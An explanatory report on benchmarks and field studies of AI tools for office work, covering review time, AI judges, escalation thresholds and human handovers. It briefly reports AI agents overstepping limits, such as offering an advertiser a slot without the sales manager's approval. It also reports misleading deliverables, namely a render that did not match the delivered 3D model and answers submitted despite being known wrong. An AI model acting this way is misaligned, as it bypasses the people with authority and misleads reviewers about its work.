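GDPval's 74% is the share of tasks on which GPT-5.2 Pro's work beat (60%) or tied with (14%) the professional's. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which an AI judge compares models with one another. Claude Opus 4.8 led that version in June 2026 with a rating of 1,890, but the rating can't be used to calculate how often the model matches a professional. The 15.8% is for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so current scores are probably higher.

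Scores depend heavily on which tasks the evaluators chose. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks but on only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects, though it ran at a lower effort setting on the latter. Both benchmarks compare the AI's work with a professional's, so buyers could form very different ideas of how much work the model can take over, depending on which benchmark they saw.

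### The time it takes to review a draft and redo it

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate how long a task takes if an expert asks an AI for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. If M is the time the AI takes, R the review time, H the time the expert needs without AI, and w the AI's win rate, then

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H.

This formula adds the AI's own time to the earlier formula for review time. For simplicity, it also assumes that the expert notices every failed draft and that correcting one always takes as long as doing the task from scratch.

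As in Lijo's calculation, experts take an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves (H) and 109 minutes to review the AI's output (R). GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task (M) and had a win rate of 39%. If the expert redoes the other 61% of tasks, the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. At median wages, the cost per task falls from $361 without AI to about $307. The AI saves time only if its win rate is above (M + R)/H, or about 28%. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so using it would have made the experts slower.

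With GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the same drafting and review times, a task would take about 275 minutes if the expert redid the drafts that only tied. If the expert accepted those drafts, it would take about 219 minutes, a little over half the time the expert needs alone.

The calculation uses average values for w and H, which makes the savings look larger than they are. GPT-5 and the other models won less often on long tasks, so the tasks that experts have to redo are longer than average. Suppose one task takes 100 minutes by hand and another takes 700, and the AI succeeds only on the short one. The win rate is 50% and the average task takes 400 minutes, so the formula gives an average of 200 minutes per task for redoing work, when the true average is 350.

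The assumption that the expert catches every failed draft matters even more. If the expert catches only a share d of them, the expected time becomes M + R + (1 − w)dH. For GPT-5 with d = 0.5, it falls from 360 minutes to about 237. The workflow then looks 1.7 times as fast as the expert alone, but about 30% of the finished pieces are failed drafts that the expert missed.

GDPval does not estimate d. Its graders could compare the AI's work with a professional's version of the same task, while a reviewer at work usually has only the draft. Even with this help, two graders agreed only 71% of the time. When other experts re-rated tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of their ratings.

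The assumption that every losing draft needs redoing is too pessimistic. The most common rating for GPT-5's losing drafts was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were bad or catastrophic. If experts redid only the drafts rated bad or catastrophic, they would redo at most 18% of all drafts and need about 185 minutes per task.

Catastrophic drafts, such as those with a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, made up about 3% of the losses, or fewer than one in 50 of all drafts. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of such mistakes. People miss a larger share of rare errors than of common ones, so a reviewer's average detection rate may overstate the chance of catching a catastrophic mistake.

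### When an AI does the checking

An organisation might hope to save much of the 109 minutes by having an AI review the drafts. The Center for AI Safety tested an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index. The judge opened each project's files and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness until its acceptance rate for four earlier systems matched the human evaluators' 3.3%.

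On newer models, the automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. At least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects the judge accepted were therefore ones that people had rejected. The judge still ranked the systems in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90, so it could help a buyer choose a model but not decide which work to send to a client.

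One bathroom design shows why the judge was too lenient. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture of the finished room, which it had made separately with an image generator. A reviewer has to open the 3D file to notice that the picture doesn't show the model, and today's AI agents often can't operate 3D software reliably.

AI review can still improve a draft before a person sees it. In the same round of tests, a second AI criticised each piece of work and the first revised it. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results. The published scores therefore include some automated review and correction, and a tool without that step may do worse.

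### CoworkerBench

GDPval's tasks leave out communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require contact with a client. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) puts an AI agent into a simulated organisation for a working day. The agent starts with a job title and a folder of standing material, such as a staff handbook. It receives work by email, chat and calendar from colleagues who have their own authority and goals and are all played by another AI model.

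The colleagues act only when the agent's actions reach them or when a script triggers them. Each of the agent's turns takes 30 simulated seconds, so a model doesn't miss deadlines just because it runs slowly. If a scripted event doesn't happen as written, the researchers discard the run.

The benchmark has 100 tasks in 60 occupations. The work is technically easy, and the hard part is knowing who may decide, who needs to know and what must stay private. In one task, the agent is a television programming director whose schedule changes at short notice. It has to update the listings and tell everyone concerned, but it may not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed. The best agent made the offer anyway on two of three attempts. On one of those, it tried to withdraw the offer but still failed the task because the advertiser had already received it.

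The tasks have 566 checks in total, and an agent passes a task only if it passes every check in it. Of these checks, 49 require the agent to bring a problem promptly to the person who decides, along with what that person needs to act. Another 65 require it to leave a decision to the person responsible for it. A further 72 require it to use its own authority instead of waiting for permission, so an agent that escalated everything would do badly.

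The researchers tested 11 models, most of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and ran every task three times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, passing 68.2% of tasks on a single run. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 57.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.3%. Astra passed 84% of tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50% every time. If its chance of passing were 68% on every task, it would have passed all three runs on about 32% of them, so its failures cluster in particular tasks. An organisation that identified these tasks could concentrate its review on them.

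| What the checks ask for | Passed, average of 11 models (%) | Passed, three strongest configurations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work the agent can do alone | 92.8 | 96.1 |
| Keeping people informed, including escalation | 81.7 | 91.1 |
| Respecting others' authority | 74.9 | 86.0 |
| Discretion and fairness | 61.3 | 74.1 |

More reasoning reduced agents' failures by 30% on checks that required an action, but by only 10% on checks that forbade one. A department that pays for a higher effort setting can therefore expect fewer unfinished jobs, but only slightly fewer unauthorised promises.

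Fifty-four professionals also worked some of the simulated days. Those without an AI assistant met 39.6% of the checks. This score probably understates what they could do in their own jobs, because they were new to the company and their clock ran eight times faster than real time. On the checks that allow a direct comparison, the average AI agent scored 26 points higher than people on technical work but only 1 point higher on discretion and fairness. That 1-point difference could be due to chance.

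An AI model judges the checks, so the scores depend on its accuracy. Human reviewers who hadn't seen its verdicts agreed with it 93.1% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other (90.4%). After two reviewers discussed their differences, the judge matched their verdict on 142 of 150 whole runs. In the other eight, the judge passed runs that the reviewers had failed, so the published scores may be slightly too high. Agreement was lower, at 81.7%, on checks about confidentiality.

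The judge did well because people had written down what to look for. The researchers showed five leading models the same kind of record without the checks and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the models objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that the judge had failed. On checks that human reviewers had rated as fair, the models overlooked 47% of the faults in the runs they approved. In another 39% of cases, they described the act but called it right. The models approved the agent's conduct in all 30 readings of the two failed television runs.

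If a department wants an AI to review another AI's work, this is a strong reason to give the reviewer specific rules, such as which promises need the sales manager's approval. Human reviewers may need such rules too, but nobody tested them this way.

Results may differ in a real office. AI agents generated the candidate tasks, and the researchers kept only those that at least one of four models had failed at least once, so the tasks are harder than a random sample of office work. The simulated colleagues may also be more patient than real ones.

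### Two readings of a high score

Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents to be accompanied by gains in real usefulness. But they think even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI could take over whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained. The AI gets one complete request and delivers one result, whereas real clients and managers change their minds, answer questions and give feedback. They predict that professionals would delegate more and spend more of their time checking.

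One of GDPval's own experiments supports their concern. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, are more sceptical. They argue that higher scores don't reliably show that a system can do knowledge work better in real settings, and ask benchmark designers to take three steps:

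- define the work activity that the tasks represent, for which they offer a list of 18, such as inspection and record-keeping
- specify the setting, including the materials, tools and role that the AI gets
- score the whole product that the next person needs, including its sources and assumptions where these matter

For the contract table, the activity would be record-keeping. The setting would include where the amendments are stored, and the product would include a clause reference for each value so that the officer could check the value.

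Their best evidence comes from an audit of 25 tasks in APEX-SWE, a software benchmark from Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents. In one task, the AI has to write a program that uploads a list of users. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty versions: one uploaded invented users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled the email addresses. All three passed every test. In 13 of the 25 tasks, the tests would accept at least some wrong content, and 11 of those 13 involved collections of records. This is relevant to purchasing departments because a table of 400 contracts is also a collection of records.

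The audit shows that some tests can pass bad work, but not how often AI systems produce it. The audit also covers a benchmark that Brand and Burnham didn't review. Their expectation is a forecast, and they offer no data on results at work.

CoworkerBench gives some support to both readings. Across nine models, its overall score correlated at 0.93 with Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. This fits the view that models with higher scores are more useful on average. But across 15 models, the index correlated at only 0.30 with how often the models kept confidences, compared with 0.87 for all other checks. The difference is based on 36 checks, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out six models that might have biased it. These correlations are also between benchmarks, so they can't show how well any score predicts results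 at an employer.

Brand and Burnham's reading seems the better guide for a buyer shortlisting tools for general office work. Hua and colleagues' reading matters more once the buyer has a particular job in mind, since a tool with a good overall score can still be weak at the duty that job depends on.

### Review, correction and escalation

Of the four benchmarks, only GDPval has a figure for how long people take to review a draft. It doesn't measure whether they would notice a fault without a professional's version to compare against, and it assumes the expert starts again instead of measuring how well they correct the draft.

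The Remote Labor Index measures a client's final decision. Many of the early failures were incomplete deliveries, such as a missing file or a truncated video, which a client might have resolved with one message. The benchmark doesn't give the client a second round and, like FrontierCode, gives no credit for near misses. APEX-Agents tests whether an AI can find the right material in a disorganized file system. An AI that can do this should leave fewer errors for a reviewer to catch, but this benchmark has no reviewer either.

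CoworkerBench is the only one of these benchmarks that tests escalation. It checks whether the agent contacts the right person in time and waits for an answer, and 27 of its checks cover whether the agent corrects mistakes and false impressions. It does not test whether people can find and repair the agent's errors. The people who decide escalated cases are simulated, so an organisation still has to find out whether its own lawyer, for example, would answer before the purchasing manager signs.

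## When a case is passed to a person and what happens next

Escalation helps only if the tool hands over the right cases and the people who receive them get a better result than the tool would have.

### The escalation threshold

Suppose the contract tool has found a notice period and can either enter it in the table or pass the contract to the company lawyer. The lawyer needs 5 minutes to settle the matter, and a wrong entry takes 100 minutes to put right later. If p is the chance that the tool's entry is right, entering it costs (1 − p) × 100 minutes on average, and passing it on costs 5. Passing it on is cheaper when (1 − p) × 100 is more than 5, which means when p is below 95%. In general,

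escalation threshold = 1 − (cost of handing over / cost of an error).

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this is the only threshold that minimises the expected cost, provided the tool's estimate of its chance of being right is accurate. The calculation resembles the one for when a model should decline a test question, except that the penalty for a wrong answer is based on the organisation's own costs. Different columns of the table may therefore need different thresholds. If a wrong governing-law entry takes only 20 minutes to correct, the threshold for that column is 75%.

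The rule assumes that the lawyer is always right. If the lawyer errs in 3% of cases, passing a contract on costs 5 + 0.03 × 100, or 8 minutes, and the threshold drops from 95% to 92%. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives this version for an AI model that hands work to a stronger model, and the arithmetic is the same for a person. If q is the chance that the receiver is right,

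threshold = q − (cost of handing over / cost of an error) = 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92.

So the lawyer has to be at least 5 percentage points more likely to be right than the tool. Estimates of q should come from the kind of case the tool hands over, which may be harder than average. If an amendment is missing, the lawyer may be right only 60% of the time, so the threshold for those contracts would be 55%. A tool that is right on 58% of these contracts should keep them, although finding the amendments would help more than keeping the contracts or handing them over.

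The rule also depends on calibration, because the tool has to estimate p. If it estimates a 97% chance of being right on each of 1,000 cells but only 90% are right, it enters them all, and the 100 errors lose 10,000 minutes. Sending all 1,000 to a lawyer who makes no mistakes would have taken 5,000. Underconfidence wastes the lawyer's time. If 99% of the cells are right but the tool estimates 90%, it sends them all to the lawyer, which takes 5,000 minutes, when the ten errors would have lost only 1,000. Shaikh proves a limit on the avoidable loss that depends on how badly calibrated the estimates are, and concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer rule for handing cases over.

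### How models decide what to hand over

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on records of real decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person.

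A model might hand over a case because it requires high confidence to decide any case itself or because its confidence in this answer is low. To separate these causes, the researchers told the models how accurate a simple rule was on similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They then estimated each model's implied threshold, the accuracy at which it would hand over half its cases.

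The implied thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% comes from extending a fitted line, and means the model would hand over more than half its cases even if it were certain to be right. Model size didn't explain the differences. The larger of two Qwen models had the higher threshold (81% against 56%), but in the GPT-5 family the smaller model had the higher one (91% against 53%).

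The models' average accuracy varied much less, from 75% to 80%. A buyer who compared them on accuracy could not have told which would keep most cases and which would hand most of them over. If a handover cost 5 and an error cost 100, GPT-5-mini would keep many cases that it should hand over. If an error cost only twice as much as a handover, Llama 3.3 70B would hand over far too many.

The researchers also left out the information about accuracy and used each model's handover rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. These estimates were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). GPT-5-mini's estimate was close to its actual accuracy on average (80% versus 78%), but it was 38 points too low on one type of loan application and 27 points too high on one type of comment. A single calibration figure from a vendor could hide errors this large. The estimates are indirect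 and some models' handover rates were erratic, so the individual gaps are less certain than the overall pattern.

Better instructions helped, especially when combined. The table shows the percentage of cases in which two models made the choice with the lower penalty when an error was penalised four times as heavily as a handover.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 62.0 | 64.7 |
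| Told the costs | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| More reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Told the costs, with more reasoning | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Training worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples that showed how to use the stated accuracy to calculate the expected loss from acting, then compare it with the loss from handing the case over. The trained model made the right choice almost every time, even on the film task, which the training examples did not include.

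When the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the share of right choices fell to about 84% on the two tasks they checked, and to between 48% and 68% when an error counted four times as much against the model as a handover. The model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. It had learned to apply the rule but not to judge its own answers. A department using such a tool would have to supply the accuracy figures itself, perhaps from past checks of scanned contracts or contracts with amendments.

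All the tasks had two possible answers and known costs, and the models were smaller or older than today's leading ones. The models' thresholds are therefore no guide to current tools, but the method is easy to repeat on a tool a department is thinking of buying.

### Asking for missing information

Sometimes a tool can't be sure because the request leaves out a detail that one question to the right person would supply. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), tests whether AI agents ask such questions. The researchers took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five essential details in each. One request asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races but doesn't define "quick".

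The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. If a question targets one of the gaps, the colleague supplies the missing detail. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The agent discovers many gaps only after it has started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database requests but not open the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A manager who expects a tool to ask all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of them.

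The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, combines the share of questions that were useful (precision) with the share of gaps that the agent settled (recall):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions to settle four of them, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent can't get a high score by asking about everything or by asking almost nothing.

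Ask-F1 ignores the time lost to questions and errors, so it can give a higher score to the agent that wastes more time. An agent that asks a single useful question and guesses the other four details wrongly has perfect precision and 20% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 33%. If each question takes 5 minutes to answer and each wrong guess wastes 100 minutes, this agent takes up 405 minutes, compared with 350 for the agent that asks 50 questions. A buyer should look at precision and recall separately and apply its own estimates of the time lost to questions and errors.

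Trinh and colleagues first gave four leading models from early 2026 all the details of the tasks. The models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the programming tasks in at least one of three attempts. When the models had to ask for the details, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the programming tasks.

The models failed in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex's questions covered only 14% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions covered 59%, but nearly two-thirds of them were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Ask-F1 of the four on database tasks (57.5%) and the worst on programming tasks (29.9%), so a model that scores well on one kind of work may not score well on another. Claude also sometimes submitted an answer it had identified as wrong.

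Newer models do much better. In December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 77.3%, both about twice Claude Opus 4.6's 38.3%. These figures appear to be the share of tasks solved, not Ask-F1. Opus 4.6 has 24% in the paper, which suggests that the test conditions have changed.

A model can still be excellent at programming and much weaker when it has to ask for missing information. Scale Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon both solve about 99% of SWE-Bench Pro V2. On HiL-Bench, which takes its programming tasks from that benchmark's predecessor, they score 57% and 62% respectively. The models ran inside different agent programs on the two benchmarks, and HiL-Bench also has database tasks, so missing information may not explain the whole gap.

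Training can also improve this skill. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model, Qwen3 32B, for each useful question, penalized it a third as much for each useless one, and added a reward for the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. A version trained only on database tasks also improved on programming tasks, and vice versa, although the team tested each version on only 30 new tasks of each kind.

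Every task in HiL-Bench is missing information, so the benchmark doesn't show how an agent handles a complete request. An agent that has learned to expect gaps might ask staff unnecessary questions. The simulated colleague also always answers immediately and correctly, whereas a busy lawyer may reply late or make mistakes.

### Which outputs reach a reviewer

An organisation can set a rule for what goes to a reviewer, such as every output with a confidence score below 99%, instead of letting the tool decide. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a study of AI in public services, tested what such a rule would do. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

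The set-ups' accuracy against human coders' labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the same rule would have sent 0.9% of outputs to a reviewer under one set-up and 41.0% under another. The table compares the default set-up with the one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Its bottom row is calculated from the others and assumes that reviewers correct every mistake they are sent.

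| | Default | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Outputs sent to a reviewer | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy of outputs not sent | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Accuracy after perfect review | 89.5% | 69.0% |

The two set-ups differ by about 1 point before review and about 20 points after it. Even perfect reviewers would make almost no difference under step-by-step reasoning, because they would see only about 11 of the 1,200 outputs, compared with 432 under the default set-up.

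Part of the difference probably comes from how Yorke obtained the score, which was the highest probability that the model gave to any topic code at one point in its output. When the model reasons first, that point may come before its final answer, so the score may not reflect its confidence in that answer. A department could easily make the same mistake and wouldn't notice it from its accuracy figures. Yorke didn't observe any reviewers, and GPT-4o is an old model, so the percentages matter less than how much they varied.

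Some organisations might prefer to run a tool several times and send a person only the cases where the outputs differ. In Yorke's data, that would have sent 291 questions for review. No reviewer would have seen another 191, for which all eight set-ups gave the same topic but the human coders gave a different one. The coders may have been wrong about some of these.

Yorke also analysed 37 policy documents from the UK and the EU. Both sets call for testing and human oversight, but they don't consistently call for organisations to report how they choose which outputs go to a reviewer. An organisation could therefore have competent reviewers with real authority and still send them the wrong cases.

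### What happened after handovers at Alibaba

To find out whether people improve the cases they receive, researchers have to follow those cases to the end. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, did this in an August 2024 field experiment on Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. The experiment covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats.

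For the first two weeks, people handled every chat. For the next 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers also supervised an AI agent, while the other 345 carried on as before. The agent handled standard requests, which made up 5.8% of all chats. Monitoring software passed a chat to the supervising worker if the request went beyond what the AI could do (a technical handover) or if the customer showed frustration or doubt (an emotional handover). Workers could also take over a chat on their own judgement. In every case, the worker then finished the chat.

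On these standard requests, chats were about 15% shorter for workers with the AI, but customers' ratings were 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. There was no significant change in how often customers came back about the same problem within a week.

Wang and colleagues compared the kinds of handover by pairing 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar chats that workers without the AI had handled from start to finish. They matched the chats on factors including problem type, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past performance. The table shows how the AI's chats differed from their pairs.

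| | Share of AI chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back (points) | Rating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical handover | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 | −0.01 |
| Emotional handover | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 | −0.52 |
| No handover | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 | −0.86 |

(Wang and colleagues give the changes in length as 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%. Those figures are differences in logarithms, which the table converts to percentages.)

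After technical handovers, people kept up service quality but took longer. After emotional handovers, chats were much longer, ratings were far lower and more customers came back. When workers stepped in on their own judgement, ratings fell less. Somewhat fewer customers also seemed to come back, but this result was not statistically significant at the usual level.

About 65% of the AI's chats went to a person, but this overall rate doesn't distinguish between types of handover. Suppose two tools each hand over 65 of every 100 chats. The first makes 60 technical and 5 emotional handovers, and the second makes 30 technical and 35 emotional ones. If the effects were the same as at Alibaba, ratings for the handed-over chats would fall by an average of 0.08 points with the first tool and 0.50 with the second.

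A lower escalation rate isn't necessarily better either. Customers rated the chats that the AI finished alone 0.86 points lower, although they were no more likely to come back. Wang and colleagues suggest that the AI solved the problems as well as people did but that customers disliked how it communicated. Chats without a handover account for about two-thirds of the total loss in ratings, and emotional handovers for less than a fifth, when each row of the table is weighted by its share of chats.

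### Timing and effort

Emotional handovers tended to come late, when the customer was often annoyed and harder to satisfy. On average, the AI had handled 57% of the exchanges in a chat before an emotional handover, compared with 35% before a technical handover and 40% before a worker stepped in on their own initiative.

Workers also did less after emotional handovers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after technical handovers, and took about a second longer to reply. An AI model rated workers as proactive in 44% of transcripts from emotional handovers and 58% from technical ones. They also asked for less information and offered weaker solutions, but showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues think workers make less effort when a chat seems beyond saving.

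This explanation is plausible, but the differences in effort are modest, and a late handover may leave less to ask about. Pay may also have played a part. Workers earned a quality bonus on ordinary chats but a flat rate on the standard requests, so they had little financial reason to rescue a bad one. Pay can't be the full explanation, because the same flat rate applied to technical handovers, where ratings held up.

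The 0.93-point drop probably overstates the harm that the AI and the late handover caused. The researchers could match chats only on how they began, but every customer in the emotional group later became frustrated or suspicious, while many in the paired chats presumably did not. Some of the frustrated customers would have given a low rating even if a person had helped them from the start. The 0.41-point drop for all standard requests doesn't have this problem, because it comes from comparing workers whom Alibaba assigned at random.

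The results still show a limitation of the simple escalation threshold, which treats q, the receiver's chance of success, as fixed. In a conversation, q may fall with every unhelpful reply. If so, waiting until the AI is clearly failing makes the receiver less likely to succeed, and a tool may need to hand over while it still has a fair chance of solving the problem.

Workers who supervised the AI also did slightly better on their ordinary chats, with ratings 0.09 points higher. They switched away from these chats less often, probably because the AI had taken some of their work. Across all chats, service was about 3% faster and quality did not change significantly. A test of only the AI's chats would have missed this benefit. The AI handled 5.8% of the work, and the benefit could shrink or grow as it takes on more.

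The AI agent dates from 2024. Current agents should need fewer technical handovers and may irritate customers less, so the shares and the size of the effects are out of date. The advantage of an early handover is more likely to last, because it depends as much on customers' patience as on the technology.

### Using AI to choose the number of readers

In a Swedish breast-screening trial, AI decided how many people looked at each case, but at least one person always did. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

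The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed in the following two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
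| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), an earlier analysis of the trial found that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Standard screening takes about 200 readings per 100 women, so this implies about 112 readings with AI, with a second reader for roughly one examination in eight.

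Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, which is good evidence that radiologists missed no more cancers with the lighter workload. The benefit to patients is less certain. Only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the next two years, a 12% reduction that was not statistically significant. Some of the 76 might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

The escalation threshold helps explain why this kind of routing can work. A second reading is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to improve the result, and it seldom does when cancer is very unlikely. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, one radiologist still has a chance to find it, whereas in Yorke's test nobody would have looked at an unflagged output. The scores were also ready before anyone had made a decision, so unlike Alibaba's workers, the second reader didn't take over a case that had already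 gone wrong.

Experiments have shown that wrong AI suggestions can mislead mammogram readers, and the trial's results include any such harm. The results don't show how much of the gain came from choosing one or two readers for each mammogram and how much came from the marks and scores the radiologists saw. The trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, so another clinic might get different results.

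The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial with a simpler arrangement, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists on every examination. One radiologist working with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, or more. The Swedish arrangement instead concentrates the second radiologist's time on the riskiest examinations.

Even a very large trial can take a long time to show whether routing affects rare errors. Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 and standard screening found 5.1, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. A purchasing department with 400 contracts can't wait for that many cases, so it needs escalation measures that work with far fewer. The next section covers these measures.

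## How to measure review, correction and escalation in a deployment

A department with few cases might combine a tool's error rate from one published study with the reviewers' detection rate from another to save effort. As in the earlier example of legal memos, the result can be wrong even if both studies are sound. Reynolds sets out a way to check each such combination.

### Where two sound studies fail to join

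Reynolds describes every study by the system tested, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. One study can supply the starting point for another only if all five match where the two studies connect, or if someone has tested whether the difference matters. For example, suppose one study looks at a model's mistakes on typed contracts, and another looks at how many of a finished tool's mistakes officers catch in scanned contracts. The studies don't match because both the system and the cases differ.

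An organisation can measure its own reviewed work instead of relying on an inference from a benchmark. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local result is used in place of the inference and doesn't confirm it.

In the paper's main example, a group of employment lawyers in Ontario is considering a tool that searches a legal database and drafts one-page memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable or how much notice an employee should get. A lawyer will check every memo line by line. The developer can point to the underlying model's high score on a legal benchmark, but each benchmark question came with the texts needed to answer it. Reynolds divides the argument from that score to the firm's decision into seven links.

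| Link | Evidence it needs | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions to new questions of the same kind | Whole groups of questions kept back for testing | Depends on the developer's evidence |
| Benchmark score to drafts on the firm's requests | Several tools tried on the same requests | Unresolved, because the firm tried only one |
| Drafts to reviewed memos | The same drafts scored before and after review | Supported for termination clauses |
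| Ordinary searches to searches that return misleading cases | Extra drafts with irrelevant cases near the top of the results | Unresolved for termination clauses |
| Termination clauses to notice periods | A separate sample of each | Defeated |
| Current version to later versions | A new test after each important change | Unresolved |
| Defect rates to a decision | A comparison with other policies, including no tool | Data alone can't settle it |

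To test the middle links, the firm samples 200 requests of each kind from recent files. Before seeing any output, two lawyers list the rulings that each memo must cite. The tool drafts each memo twice, once from ordinary search results and once with irrelevant cases added. Different lawyers review the two drafts. Scorers grade each draft before and after review, without knowing which version they have. A memo is faulty if a citation doesn't lead to a real source or doesn't support the claim it's attached to, or if the memo omits a ruling that the two lawyers listed.

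The firm decides in advance to accept a use only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos are faulty, and if every citation left after review leads to a source. Reynolds invented the following results to show how the audit works. Each row covers 200 memos.

| Request and search results | Faulty drafts | Faulty after review | 95% limit on the true rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
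| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 | 1 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, misleading cases added | 46 | 2 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period, ordinary | 52 | 18 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice period, misleading cases added | 61 | 24 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |

With ordinary searches, the fault rates in the drafts differ only moderately, at 19% for termination clauses and 26% for notice periods. After review, the rates are 0.5% and 9%. Most of the final difference therefore comes from the review, and a test of the drafts alone would not have shown it. Averaging over both kinds of request gives 19 faulty memos in 400, or 4.75%. That is above the 3% limit, so the firm would have ruled out the use for termination clauses, which passed when measured separately.

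The second row shows why the firm needs a limit as well as a rate. Only 1% of those memos were faulty, but 200 memos are too few to rule out a true rate just above 3%. Even with no dead citations in 200 memos, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

Reynolds acknowledges that an evaluator can make a failed claim pass by narrowing it. A firm that sees the results before settling on its claim could always find some group of requests on which the tool did well. Writing down the claim and the pass mark before the test makes this harder, though someone still has to judge whether a narrow use is worth having.

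### A small set of measures

The purchasing department can cover review, correction and escalation with seven measures.

| Measure | Formula | Data source | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Wrong outputs noticed / wrong outputs reviewed | Seeded errors, or an expert recheck | Seeds may be easier to spot than real errors |
| Harmful override rate | Correct outputs made wrong / correct outputs reviewed | The tool's version, the final version and an expert recheck | A small rate can still add more errors than review removes |
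| Time to a usable result | All time spent on instructions, waiting, review, correction and redoing / usable results | Logs and a timed sample | Careless review looks fast |
| Final error rate | Approved outputs still wrong / approved outputs | Expert recheck of a random sample | The expert may miss the same errors as the reviewer |
| Missed escalation rate | Cases wrongly kept / cases that needed escalation | Planted cases, or a sample of the cases kept | Nobody can find missed cases by looking only at escalated ones |
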